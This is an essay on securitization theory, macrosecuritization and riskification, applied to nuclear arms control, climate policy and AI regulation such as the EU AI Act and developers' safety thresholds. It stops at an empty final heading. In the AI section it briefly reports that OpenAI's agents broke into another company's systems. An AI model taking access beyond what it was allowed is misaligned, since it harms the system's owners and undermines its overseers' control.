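# Security Framing of Dangerous Technologies and Its Effects on AI Restraint

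## What it means to treat a technology as a security issue

Governments handle most technologies through ordinary politics, by taxing, licensing, subsidising and publicly debating them. They have treated a few, including nuclear weapons, differently. States built these weapons in secret because they thought their survival depended on it, and later agreed to limit their testing and spread, also in the name of survival. Scholars of International Relations call this change of treatment securitization, the process by which a political community comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival and so accepts measures it would refuse in normal politics. (In finance, the same word means turning loans into tradable securities. Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, credits the Danish scholar Ole Wæver with bringing it into the study of security in 1989.) Politicians and companies now argue over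 whether security is a reason to slow the development of artificial intelligence or to speed it up, and the theory offers a way to analyse their arguments.

Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and other researchers in Copenhagen, who became known as the Copenhagen School. The main statement of the idea is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). In an existing debate, traditionalists wanted security studies to keep to political and military matters, while "wideners" wanted to include the economy, society and the environment. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde sided with the wideners on the range of issues, but they defined security as a particular type of politics that people can apply to any of them. Wæver had already rejected a looser definition in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), because if security covers everything that can hurt anyone, it becomes another word for whatever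 is politically desirable. He identified what was peculiar to the field as urgency, a state claiming the right to extraordinary means, and a threat that would, if it succeeded, leave the community unable to decide anything else.

### From claim to acceptance

Wæver's central claim is that "security" is a speech act, a notion he took from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an action performed by speaking, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. An official who calls a development a security issue moves it into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

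Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a new laboratory technique would let a small team make a virus able to kill a tenth of the population, and asks for power to close laboratories and keep their results secret. The minister is the speaker. The population is the referent object, the thing whose survival the speaker says is at stake. The technique is the threat, though the minister could instead have named the people who might use it, or a foreign state. Closure and secrecy are the extraordinary measures. Parliament is the audience, the people whose acceptance the minister needs.

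Not everyone can make such a speech effectively. Wæver thought that security claims come from elites speaking in an institutional voice. A blogger with the same facts would probably fail to convince people. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, lists the conditions that Wæver later said help a claim succeed: its form, the speaker's position, and the history that people associate with the threat. For example, people in a country that has been through an epidemic will listen to the minister more readily.

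So far the minister has only made a securitizing move. In Léonard and Kaunert's summary of the theory, the issue becomes a security issue once the audience accepts the move. If parliament refuses, the move has failed. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, places issues on a range. At one end are matters that the state leaves alone. In the middle are politicized matters, which governments handle through debate, budgets and law. At the other end are securitized matters, for which governments set aside the usual rules. Laboratory safety is in the middle in most countries, and the minister is asking parliament to move it to the securitized end.

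Calling an issue a security problem is risky because the speaker stakes the authority of the state on it. Wæver compares the move to raising a bet. He reads the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 as a failed speech act, because the call to defend the order had worked in earlier crises but nobody in the leadership would make it this time. Small states sometimes avoid the risk. He notes that Finland was careful not to call Soviet pressure a security problem when it could do nothing about it.

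Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the danger is real. Conversely, a community can ignore a danger that later destroys it.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver rejected the common assumption that more security is better after studying Cold War Europe, where the eastern governments could suppress almost any contact with the West by declaring it a danger to the state. Willy Brandt and other West German advocates of détente concluded that they would gain more room for change if those governments felt less threatened. Much of the East–West diplomacy of the 1970s and 1980s, including the human rights part of the Helsinki Accords, became a negotiation over which matters the regimes could treat as security issues and which they had to leave to ordinary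 politics. Wæver called moving an issue out of emergency mode "desecuritization" and summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" He says détente arguably softened the societies in which the revolutions of 1989 took place, but he does not claim that it caused them.

In Wæver's account, security and insecurity both describe a community that faces a threat, so they are not opposites. They differ in whether the community has a response. People who face no threat do not talk about security, so a government cannot get out of this condition by adding more security.

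Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes a related worry in the Copenhagen School, that security language puts the state at the centre and invites escalating responses outside legal and political limits. Wæver discussed the practical problems with "environmental security", a phrase that had become popular by the early 1990s. He observed that pollution is mostly unintended, while the security field developed around hostile intent. He cited Richard Moss, who warned that the label leads people to rely on centralised state bodies badly suited to global environmental change, and Daniel Deudney, who warned that national feeling is closely tied to war and to thinking in terms of "us" and "them". People who think that way look abroad for the cause of the problem and overlook their own part in it. Security also has a conservative bias, since it defends what exists whether or not it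 deserves defending. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as an economic matter and make producers, consumers and tax officials account for the damage.

These objections apply unevenly to dangerous technologies, because some technological harm is intended and some of it does call for a strong state. Deudney's point applies most strongly when two rivals are developing the same technology, because each can name the other as the danger and ignore the risk from its own laboratories.

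Wæver still allows, at the end of the same chapter, that securitization may at times seem necessary, and his example is a case of restraint. After the Cold War, François Mitterrand and other European leaders argued that the alternative to integration was a return to a Europe of war. They presented fragmentation itself as the threat, which gave states a security reason to limit their own freedom of action.

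### Terrorism and climate change

McDonald follows terrorism and climate change through all the steps in the United States, Britain and Australia, three leading participants in the "war on terror". The comparison is useful because terrorism drew the emergency response even though climate change, in his assessment, is plainly the greater threat to life.

Every step is easy to find in the case of terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush wrote in the preamble to the National Security Strategy of 2002 that America must "make use of every tool in our arsenal". The British and Australian defence ministries made similar claims in major policy papers the following year. Both the American public and Congress agreed. Public support for military action in Afghanistan came close to 90 per cent in October 2001, and Congress voted by large margins for force there and, a year later,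 in Iraq. The British and Australian publics were more divided over Iraq. The measures included two wars and long occupations, wider powers of surveillance and detention, a new Department of Homeland Security and secret CIA prisons. None of this followed automatically from the attacks. McDonald cites Richard Jackson, who argues that the invasions would have been less likely if American leaders had called the attacks a crime instead of an act of war.

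Climate change took longer to reach even the first step, as none of the three governments made a securitizing move in the early 2000s. The American strategy of 2002 mentions it only in passing, and the British and Australian papers of 2003 do not mention it at all. The Biden administration's 2022 strategy described climate change as potentially existential for all nations, and British and Australian officials included it among national security concerns in 2023. Australians had already ranked it as a more serious concern than international terrorism in a 2019 poll, although McDonald notes that their concern tends to fall when a government commits to acting.

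Emergency measures still did not follow. McDonald suggests that these might include an international ban on mining or burning fossil fuels, sanctions or even military intervention against heavy emitters, and a body with power to enforce climate commitments. States have not even agreed on financial penalties for missing their targets. Wæver himself conceded that this was a difficulty for the theory, since a threat had been declared and an audience persuaded without emergency measures resulting.

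Terrorism is easier to treat as a security issue than climate change because it is sudden, has a culprit and happens in a particular place, while the harm from climate change is slow and spread out. A government can also send troops or widen police powers on its own, but no state can stop warming alone. Cass Sunstein adds that Americans expected action against terrorism to bring quick benefits at a cost they would accept, and did not expect the same of action on climate change. McDonald accepts these explanations but gives most weight to the beliefs of political leaders. The Bush administration, for example, paid for two wars but presented higher fuel prices as a threat to the American way of life.

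That explanation fits the early 2000s better than the years since. The Biden administration called climate change potentially existential but took no emergency measures, so leaders' beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. It seems at least as important that no state can solve the problem alone, which also matters for any technology that several countries can build. A government that stops alone may bear the burden of stopping and still be exposed to the danger.

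### Disputes over the theory

Balzacq thinks the Copenhagen School put too much emphasis on words. He calls its approach "philosophical" and contrasts it with a "sociological" one, in which security problems grow out of routines, tools and professional habits, sometimes without anyone intending to create them. An official who adds a type of computer chip to an export control list may be doing security work even if no leader has declared a threat. McDonald's findings give this view some support, since most of the counter-terrorism apparatus stayed in place after governments stopped talking about a war on terror. In the School's defence, Wæver had written in 1995 that the speech act needs means behind it, such as an army or a police force. Balzacq also describes his two approaches as ideal types that most studies mix. The remaining difference is whether researchers look at speeches or at budgets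 and regulations.

It is harder to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in speaking from what the speaker brings about by speaking. A judge sentences a prisoner by pronouncing the sentence, whatever the prisoner thinks of it, while a lawyer's plea for mercy succeeds only if the judge relents. Wæver's early account treats declaring something a security issue as an act of the first kind, but requiring an audience to accept the declaration makes it the second kind. Stritzel (2007) counts this among several internal tensions in the theory. Balzacq treats the declaration as an act of persuasion.

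It is unclear whom a speaker must persuade to make something a security issue, or how firmly. Paul Roe, studying the British decision to invade Iraq, could not assume that the public was the relevant audience, because Parliament was also a candidate. An audience's silence may mean consent or only indifference. Balzacq proposes looking for the "empowering audience", which has a direct connection to the issue and can let the speaker act. He also distinguishes moral support, which a government seeks from the public, from formal support, such as a vote in the legislature, which is usually what permits the measure. His approach helps a good deal with war powers but, as he admits, helps less where a threat becomes common knowledge without anyone having visibly agreed to it. Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, reviewed 32 empirical studies and concluded that audiences help shape both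 the threat and the policy, as well as accepting or rejecting them. McDonald thinks that no general rule will settle what counts as acceptance, and that each study has to establish it for its own case.

The last dispute is about ethics. Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), argues that securitization is sometimes justified, particularly against urgent threats. Borrowing from just war theory, she asks whether the threat is real, whether what it threatens deserves protection, and whether the response will do more good than harm. Wæver's account leaves no room for the first test, because he holds that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which they can easily do for their own ends. Applying Floyd's test requires trusting someone's judgement of the danger, and for a technology whose worst harms have not yet happened, that judgement is a prediction. Wæver's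 account avoids this difficulty, but it allows an alarm to be judged warranted only in hindsight, by its effects. Balzacq argues, consistently with either view, that if leaders help to create a threat by defining it, the public can hold them responsible for the definition as well as the response.

Definitions of AI as a security issue already conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some name adversaries and call for extraordinary measures. Others treat AI as a source of possible harm for regulators to manage over the long term, which Olaf Corry calls riskification. The texts also differ over whether AI endangers the nation or humanity as a whole. The latter view is an example of what Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that these framings lead to divergent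 and sometimes contradictory policies. Twenty-five texts are good evidence of how people talk about AI, but weaker evidence that this talk produced the policies.

The contradiction is unsurprising, because the minister in the imaginary parliament could have used the same facts about the virus to ask for money to master the technique before a rival did, and could have called that security too. A minister who calls something a security issue claims priority for it and unusual powers for the state, and a government can use these either to build a technology faster or to stop building it.

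## Whose survival is at stake: the nation or humanity

The minister in the imaginary parliament named the country's population as the referent object, but the virus would not stop at the border. If the minister had said that humanity was in danger, parliament alone could not have accepted the claim, because other governments would also have to act on it. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver studied claims on this scale in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Until then, the Copenhagen School had concentrated on a middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. It expected most securitization to happen there, because such groups can easily present each other as threats, while it is harder to find an audience for claims about individuals or the whole world.

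Buzan and Wæver then introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization at scales between the middle level and the whole world. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones quotes their description of an "overarching securitisation" that organises many smaller ones and may absorb them. Their examples include the Cold War and the war on terror. During the Cold War, for instance, American leaders presented communism as a threat to the free world, and governments in many countries could then describe a local insurgency as part of the same struggle.

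The free world is larger than any state, but it still has a human enemy, whereas a claim that nuclear war threatens all of humanity involves no such enemy. Buzan and Wæver noted that people had made claims of this kind about nuclear annihilation during the Cold War and later about the environment, but that these rarely competed successfully with the claims states make against each other. They thought this could change with international circumstances. A politician who promises to save "civilization" is speaking for humanity only if the people to be saved include the rival's population.

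### Sears's theory of failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of International Relations, tried to explain why claims on behalf of humanity so often lose. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) defined the threats that concerned him as human-made dangers that could cause at least the collapse of civilization and at most human extinction. He wanted governments to treat them as security matters, but warned that treating them as national security could make them worse. He developed his explanation in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

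Sears studied what he called "macrosecuritization failure". By his definition, this occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action as a way to survive, but states do not then do enough to remove or reduce the danger. This test is harder to pass than the Copenhagen School's, because an audience can accept a claim and still do too little, as with climate change. Like Floyd's test, it depends on someone's judgement of the danger, but it also requires judging what response would be enough.

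No world body has both the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and the means to act on it. Sears therefore treats the great powers as the actors who decide whether a threat to humanity is handled as an emergency. They make many of the claims that humanity is in danger and are also the main audience for them. They can restrain a technology if they agree that it endangers everyone, but when they are rivals, each tends to put its own power and safety first.

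There are two competing accounts of the danger. In a humanity framing, the technology itself is the threat, and the remedies are mutual restraint, inspection and some loss of sovereignty. In a national framing, the threat is a rival who may get the technology or use it better, and the remedies are arms, deterrence and staying ahead. A government will find it hard to follow both. Giving up a weapon to an international body makes everyone safer if all states do it, but exposes a state that complies while another cheats.

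Sears names three conditions that decide whether the national or the humanity framing prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since leaders who expect it to shift have more reason to fear a rival and to distrust limits that might lock them into a worse position. The second is the power and interests of the domestic actors who press security claims on the government, such as scientists, armed forces and legislators. The third is what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. The national framing prevails when leaders fear the other state more than the technology.

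His three main cases are the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. He also surveyed a longer list of ten attempts. Four at least partly succeeded: those against biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, ozone depletion, and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war). The other six concerned the control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and artificial intelligence. Humanity framing can evidently succeed, but four of the ten attempts concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are not ten independent tests.

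### The attempt to control atomic energy

In 1944, while the first atomic bombs were still being built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill, without success, to approach the Soviet Union about controlling atomic weapons. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb argued publicly that no country could keep the secret for long and that an arms race would endanger everyone. In November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, in January 1946.

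The American government now needed a proposal, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, turned to a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied most of the physics. Their report, published in March 1946 and known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, started from the fact that the mines and plants that produce fuel for power stations can also produce the explosive for bombs. An inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess the owner's intentions, which could change. The report therefore concluded that a treaty that banned bombs and relied on inspectors would fail.

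The advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries would keep the harmless work, such as research with radioactive isotopes. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because a government running its own enrichment plant would be in breach whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a state seizing the ones on its soil would alarm the rest without gaining a monopoly. The report proposed no punishments and left open when the United States would hand over its knowledge and give up its bombs.

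Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan to the commission. Baruch began his speech on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." He kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

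Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament before control. States would sign a convention against making, holding or using atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months of its entry into force. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so this plan would have disarmed it before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have surveyed and controlled Soviet uranium while the Americans still had their weapons.

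Neither side conceded much. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued until 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test.

All of Sears's conditions favoured national framing. The distribution of power was very unstable because the war had removed Germany and Japan as great powers and given the United States an atomic monopoly. Everyone expected the monopoly to end, and American estimates of how long it would last ranged from a few years to twenty. American leaders wanted to keep their lead until they felt safe, while Soviet leaders wanted to catch up before accepting limits. Stalin had ordered a crash atomic programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

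American scientists had public sympathy and a large part in writing the March report, but they did not control the outcome. Any treaty had to pass the Senate, and Congress was so worried about atomic secrets that its Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 barred sharing them even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. In the Soviet Union, no independent group of scientists could make a public case, and Lavrentiy Beria, until recently chief of the secret police, headed the atomic programme.

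Matthew Rendall argues in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Truman told Baruch that summer that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. He saw the bomb as both a danger to the world and protection for the United States.

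The case illustrates the theory well, but it is a weak test because all the conditions point the same way. We cannot tell from it which condition mattered most, or whether changing one would have helped. If scientists had had more influence in Washington, the offer might have been more generous, but Stalin might still have turned it down.

### Why each generation keeps the bomb

The failure of 1946 explains why countries built nuclear arsenals, but not why the arsenals still exist after eighty years of warnings. Rendall's article in the *European Journal of International Relations* builds on Sears to address this question.

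Part of his answer is timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened the future of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and even many politicians wanted international control or a world government, while others thought the bomb was just a larger version of an ordinary weapon. That doubt was reasonable, since the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946. By the time hydrogen bombs and large arsenals had made the danger widely recognised, governments had built alliances, war plans and industries around nuclear weapons, which made them hard to remove. Rendall calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar of technology David Collingridge. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not learn what harm the technology will do until it has become hard to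 change.

Nuclear weapons also appear to work as a deterrent. Many people believe they make major wars rarer, but far more destructive when one finally comes. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits go mainly to people alive now and soon, while much of the expected harm falls on people in the distant future.

Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. A leader then faces a risk of about 4 per cent over a four-year term. The risk is 26 per cent over thirty years and 63 per cent over a century. If the first generation survives its thirty years, the next also faces a 26 per cent risk and has the same reason to keep the weapons. Disaster can therefore result even if each generation acts sensibly in its own interest. Rendall, in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*,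 concludes that deterrence is exploitative if it works as its defenders say, because the living gain safety at the expense of later generations.

Rendall does not think that voters reason so coldly. Surveys from the Cold War and more recent years suggest that many Americans and Russians see a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues argued that this is because people place nuclear war in the distant future, while unemployment and inflation affect them now, and because they believe they can do nothing about nuclear war. Few people alive have experienced a nuclear attack, which makes the danger still harder to picture. Politicians who hold office for only a few years have a strong incentive to leave the problem to their successors. Rendall calls this neglect of rare disasters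 the "tragedy of the uncommons". Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers in a state-centred political structure tend to "eternalize" such threats.

Rendall's claim that deterrence must eventually fail holds only if the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls close to zero. If governments could halve that risk every decade from the same starting point of 1 per cent, the chance of a nuclear war over all future time would stay below 20 per cent. The historical record doesn't show that they can do this indefinitely, but people who want to manage deterrence better can cite the possibility in reply to those who want to abolish it.

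He expects the same pattern if governments cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Spraying would relieve the heat each year, tempting governments to keep emitting greenhouse gases until a war or a pandemic interrupted the spraying and temperatures jumped. He is less sure about artificial intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that early success in getting advanced systems to pursue their designers' aims could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done. But many writers expect the danger from AI to end once researchers have solved that problem. If they are right, the comparison with deterrence fails, because later generations would not face the same gamble. Rendall replies that the solution might be gradual and incomplete, or might not last.

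### Framing or rivalry

A sceptic can accept all of this history and still doubt that framing caused any of it. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1946, and only one had the bomb. Each would have protected itself whatever language its leaders used, so national framing may only reflect the rivalry. Sears's argument is open to this objection because the distribution of power and the interests of domestic groups exist before any framing. It would also be circular to infer from a plan's collapse that leaders put the nation first, and then to explain the collapse by that fact. A fair test needs evidence of how leaders saw the danger before the outcome was known, preferably from private papers, where they had no public to impress.

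Washington and Moscow were still adversaries when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and to ban biological weapons in 1972, so rivalry alone cannot explain both the deadlock of 1946 and these agreements. Framing may explain the difference, but the superpowers may also have had less to lose from the later agreements, and the comparison does not rule that out.

The Baruch Plan offers a closer comparison. Relations with the Soviet Union worsened between March and June 1946, but not enough to explain how much the American proposal changed. Lilienthal's advisers thought the danger was nationally owned plants, so they designed an authority to run them. Baruch thought the danger was a state that would cheat, so he made punishment and the veto his central demands. These views of the threat shaped the proposals but probably did not decide the result, since the March version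 would also have put Soviet uranium under foreign control, which Stalin was unlikely to welcome. In this case, the existing rivalry seems to have limited how much framing mattered.

The two framings may not have to compete. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, shares Sears's aim of putting humanity's survival first, but argues that this will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. This is plausible, since a large nuclear war would destroy the states that rely on nuclear weapons for their survival. A government could therefore protect everyone by giving up a weapon for national reasons. But a commitment based on national interest lasts only as long as the government sees its interest that way, and an unstable balance of power would change that view.

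### Who speaks for humanity

Baruch's speech invoked the survival of the world, but his terms let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. Soviet officials therefore treated the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a general form of this suspicion about Sears's 2020 article, not his dissertation. They credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security into research on existential risk, where most writers had assumed that security was a good thing. But they see his framework as itself a securitizing move, with humanity as its referent object.

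Hobson and Corry object that "humanity" has never been a neutral word. People who spoke in its name have often excluded others by classing them as savages. Treating everyone as one endangered population also hides that some countries produce most of the danger and others are more exposed to it. Hobson and Corry add that Sears assumed the logic of security would stay the same whatever was being protected. In their view, that logic took its present form in the 1940s, together with the institutions of national security, and still reflects the habits of sovereign power and the division into "us" and "them" that worried Deudney.

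If that logic extends to the whole planet, someone must decide what threatens humanity and what may be done about it. Hobson and Corry expect a global security elite to make these decisions within the existing hierarchy of states, and warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". To show where this can lead, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as pointing towards surveillance of the entire planet. They also fear that emergency powers to counter merely possible dangers could spread without limit.

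A defender of Sears can answer that the criticism is about who decides and what they may do, not whether the danger is shared. A nuclear winter would starve people in countries that had no say in the war, and those people have the most to gain from limits on the countries that could start one. National framing is no safer on the question of who decides, since a government that invokes its own survival does not ask outsiders for consent.

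One can also test whether a claim to speak for humanity is sincere by asking whether the proposed measures would bind the speaker as tightly as everyone else. The Acheson–Lilienthal report does fairly well on this test, because the Authority would have taken over American plants too and built others abroad. The Baruch Plan does worse, because other countries would have had to accept control before the United States gave up its weapons.

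The test does not remove the whole difficulty. In his paper on deterrence, Lewis-Jones concedes that if a measure taken for the whole world goes wrong, the whole world suffers. Yet he considers a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force, which is close to what Hobson and Corry fear. Sears relies instead on agreement among the great powers, which avoids a world government but leaves most of humanity out of the decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main legal limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, recognised five states as nuclear powers and required all other members to forgo them.

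## Treating a danger as a risk to manage instead of a threat to defeat

People who make security claims, whether for the nation or for humanity, describe something that will destroy the community unless someone stops it. Officials often talk about danger differently. A central banker who wants banks to hold more capital fears a disaster, but she names no enemy and asks for no emergency powers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, treated claims like hers as a separate kind of speech act called riskification.

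Corry was answering scholars who thought risk had become the new security. In their view, governments had made exceptional measures permanent and begun to use them against hypothetical dangers. Corry took this worry seriously, but he thought the Copenhagen School had never made clear how a risk differs from a threat.

### Causes and conditions

He distinguishes a threat, which is a direct cause of harm, from a risk, which is a condition that makes harm possible. In the earlier example of the laboratory technique, the direct cause of an epidemic would be a team that makes the virus and releases it. The conditions include companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking who is buying, and hospitals with no spare beds. A government can defend against the team by arresting its members. To deal with the shortage of beds, it has to add beds and keep them, whether or not such a team exists.

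Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry's formula for riskification, "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". Much of that plan concerns the referent object, the thing to be protected. Corry expects riskification to produce lasting programmes that make a society less vulnerable and better able to govern itself, whereas securitization focuses attention on whoever or whatever is attacking it.

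| | Securitization | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the danger | A direct cause, often an identifiable enemy | Conditions that make harm possible |
| Object protected | A community under attack from outside | The same community, made less vulnerable |
| Time horizon | Immediate | Long and open-ended |
| Measure | Emergency action outside the normal rules | Lasting precaution, such as monitoring and safety margins |
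| Who decides | Political leaders and security agencies | Often regulators and technical experts, though Corry names no particular actor |

Riskification also differs from ordinary politics, though less sharply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues in which ordinary politics trades one good against another. In ordinary politics, a government might accept a few more laboratory accidents to make research cheaper. Under a risk logic, it would add a safety margin and pay for it even in years when nothing goes wrong. Under a threat logic, it could secretly close the laboratories.

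The last row of the table is the least settled. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not say who does the riskifying, and they suppose it is whoever has the power to make precaution legitimate. In many fields that means specialists, because few other people can judge a probability or a margin of safety. Moving an issue from generals to risk assessors may therefore calm the discussion without leading to more of the public argument that Wæver wanted.

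### Climate policy as risk politics

Corry applied his distinction to climate change, which a number of scholars believed governments had securitized. They could cite many speeches and documents. Oels (2012), in *From 'Securitization' of Climate Change to 'Climatization' of the Security Field*, traces this framing back to 2003, when the Pentagon commissioned a study of abrupt climate change whose worst-case scenario included mass migration, war and even the breakdown of civilization. Britain took the subject to the United Nations Security Council in 2007. The next year, two senior European Union officials, Javier Solana and Benita Ferrero-Waldner, presented a paper calling climate change a "threat multiplier".

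That paper's proposals were much milder than its language. It called for early warning of conflict and migration, a new climate treaty, and help for poorer countries in cutting emissions and adapting. Oels found no evidence that climate policy anywhere had involved undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. A strict follower of the Copenhagen School would have to call this a failed securitization, and McDonald's later study left the same puzzle. Corry argues that much of what people called climate security was risk politics. Greenhouse gases come from a society's own power stations and farms, so there is no outside enemy to repel, and the proposed policies were programmes of permanent change. If Corry is right, the absence of emergency measures needs no special explanation.

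Oels prefers a third account, in which soldiers and intelligence officials took up climate change as part of their daily work, applied habits such as scenario planning to it, and in turn adopted climate modelling and risk management. She concedes that these changes were still hard to detect when she wrote.

Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, offer the best evidence for Corry's reading, although they classify riskification as a milder form of securitization, whereas Corry treats it as separate. They coded 388 United Nations and European Union documents on climate change adaptation from 1972 to 2023 and interviewed eleven officials. They distinguished threat logic from risk logic by the language used, who gained authority, and the tools officials used. Threat logic involves dramatic imagery, higher political authority and often military means, while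 risk logic involves talk of vulnerability, scientific experts and assessment matrices.

By these measures, the United Nations treated climate change as a risk to manage. Its agencies largely neglected adaptation until the late 1980s, when experts concluded that countries would miss their targets for cutting emissions. United Nations bodies then spent two decades producing technical guidelines, handbooks and methods for assessing vulnerability. By the late 2000s, member governments had adopted the vocabulary of these documents, and the European Union copied much of it. The European Commission's first adaptation strategy, in 2013, adopted almost all of the approach in an earlier report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific advisory body.

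Adaptation consists of preparing for harm, so it is the part of climate policy where risk management is most expected. The study is therefore weaker evidence about efforts to cut emissions. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, an essay published by E-International Relations, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about climate governance as a whole. It argues that portraying climate change as a security threat made it a matter of national interest and so discouraged joint action. That argument depends on the portrayal having had real effects on policy, but the documents suggest that its effects on adaptation were small.

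### Risk rules for artificial intelligence

Governments and companies have since written AI rules that fit the right-hand column of the table. The most developed are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Regulators do not have to show that the model has hurt anyone or that its developer is hostile. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and the European Commission can update it as the technology changes.

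A company that provides such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the system. Signatories must decide beforehand how much risk they will accept and include a safety margin, much as Corry's theory would predict. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

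These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that amending legislation in July had delayed these rules until December 2027 and August 2028.

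Developers' own safety frameworks set thresholds, which are dangerous capabilities described in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for these capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold, or the company cannot show that it falls short, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before work continues. Anthropic published the first prominent policy of this type in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them.

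By late 2026 some of these thresholds had taken effect. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level and a "Critical" level for each type of danger. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later, reserving its most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The company acted because it could not rule out the danger, as precaution requires. But its own agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, a few weeks earlier, so the written threshold was probably not the only reason for its caution.

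The International AI Safety Report provides evidence for rules like these but does not impose any. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts write it, and some thirty countries nominate members of its advisory panel. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. Like the climate panel, it summarises research without recommending particular policies. The first edition, in 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early, but may be too late if they wait for proof.

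### Reasons to prefer the risk frame

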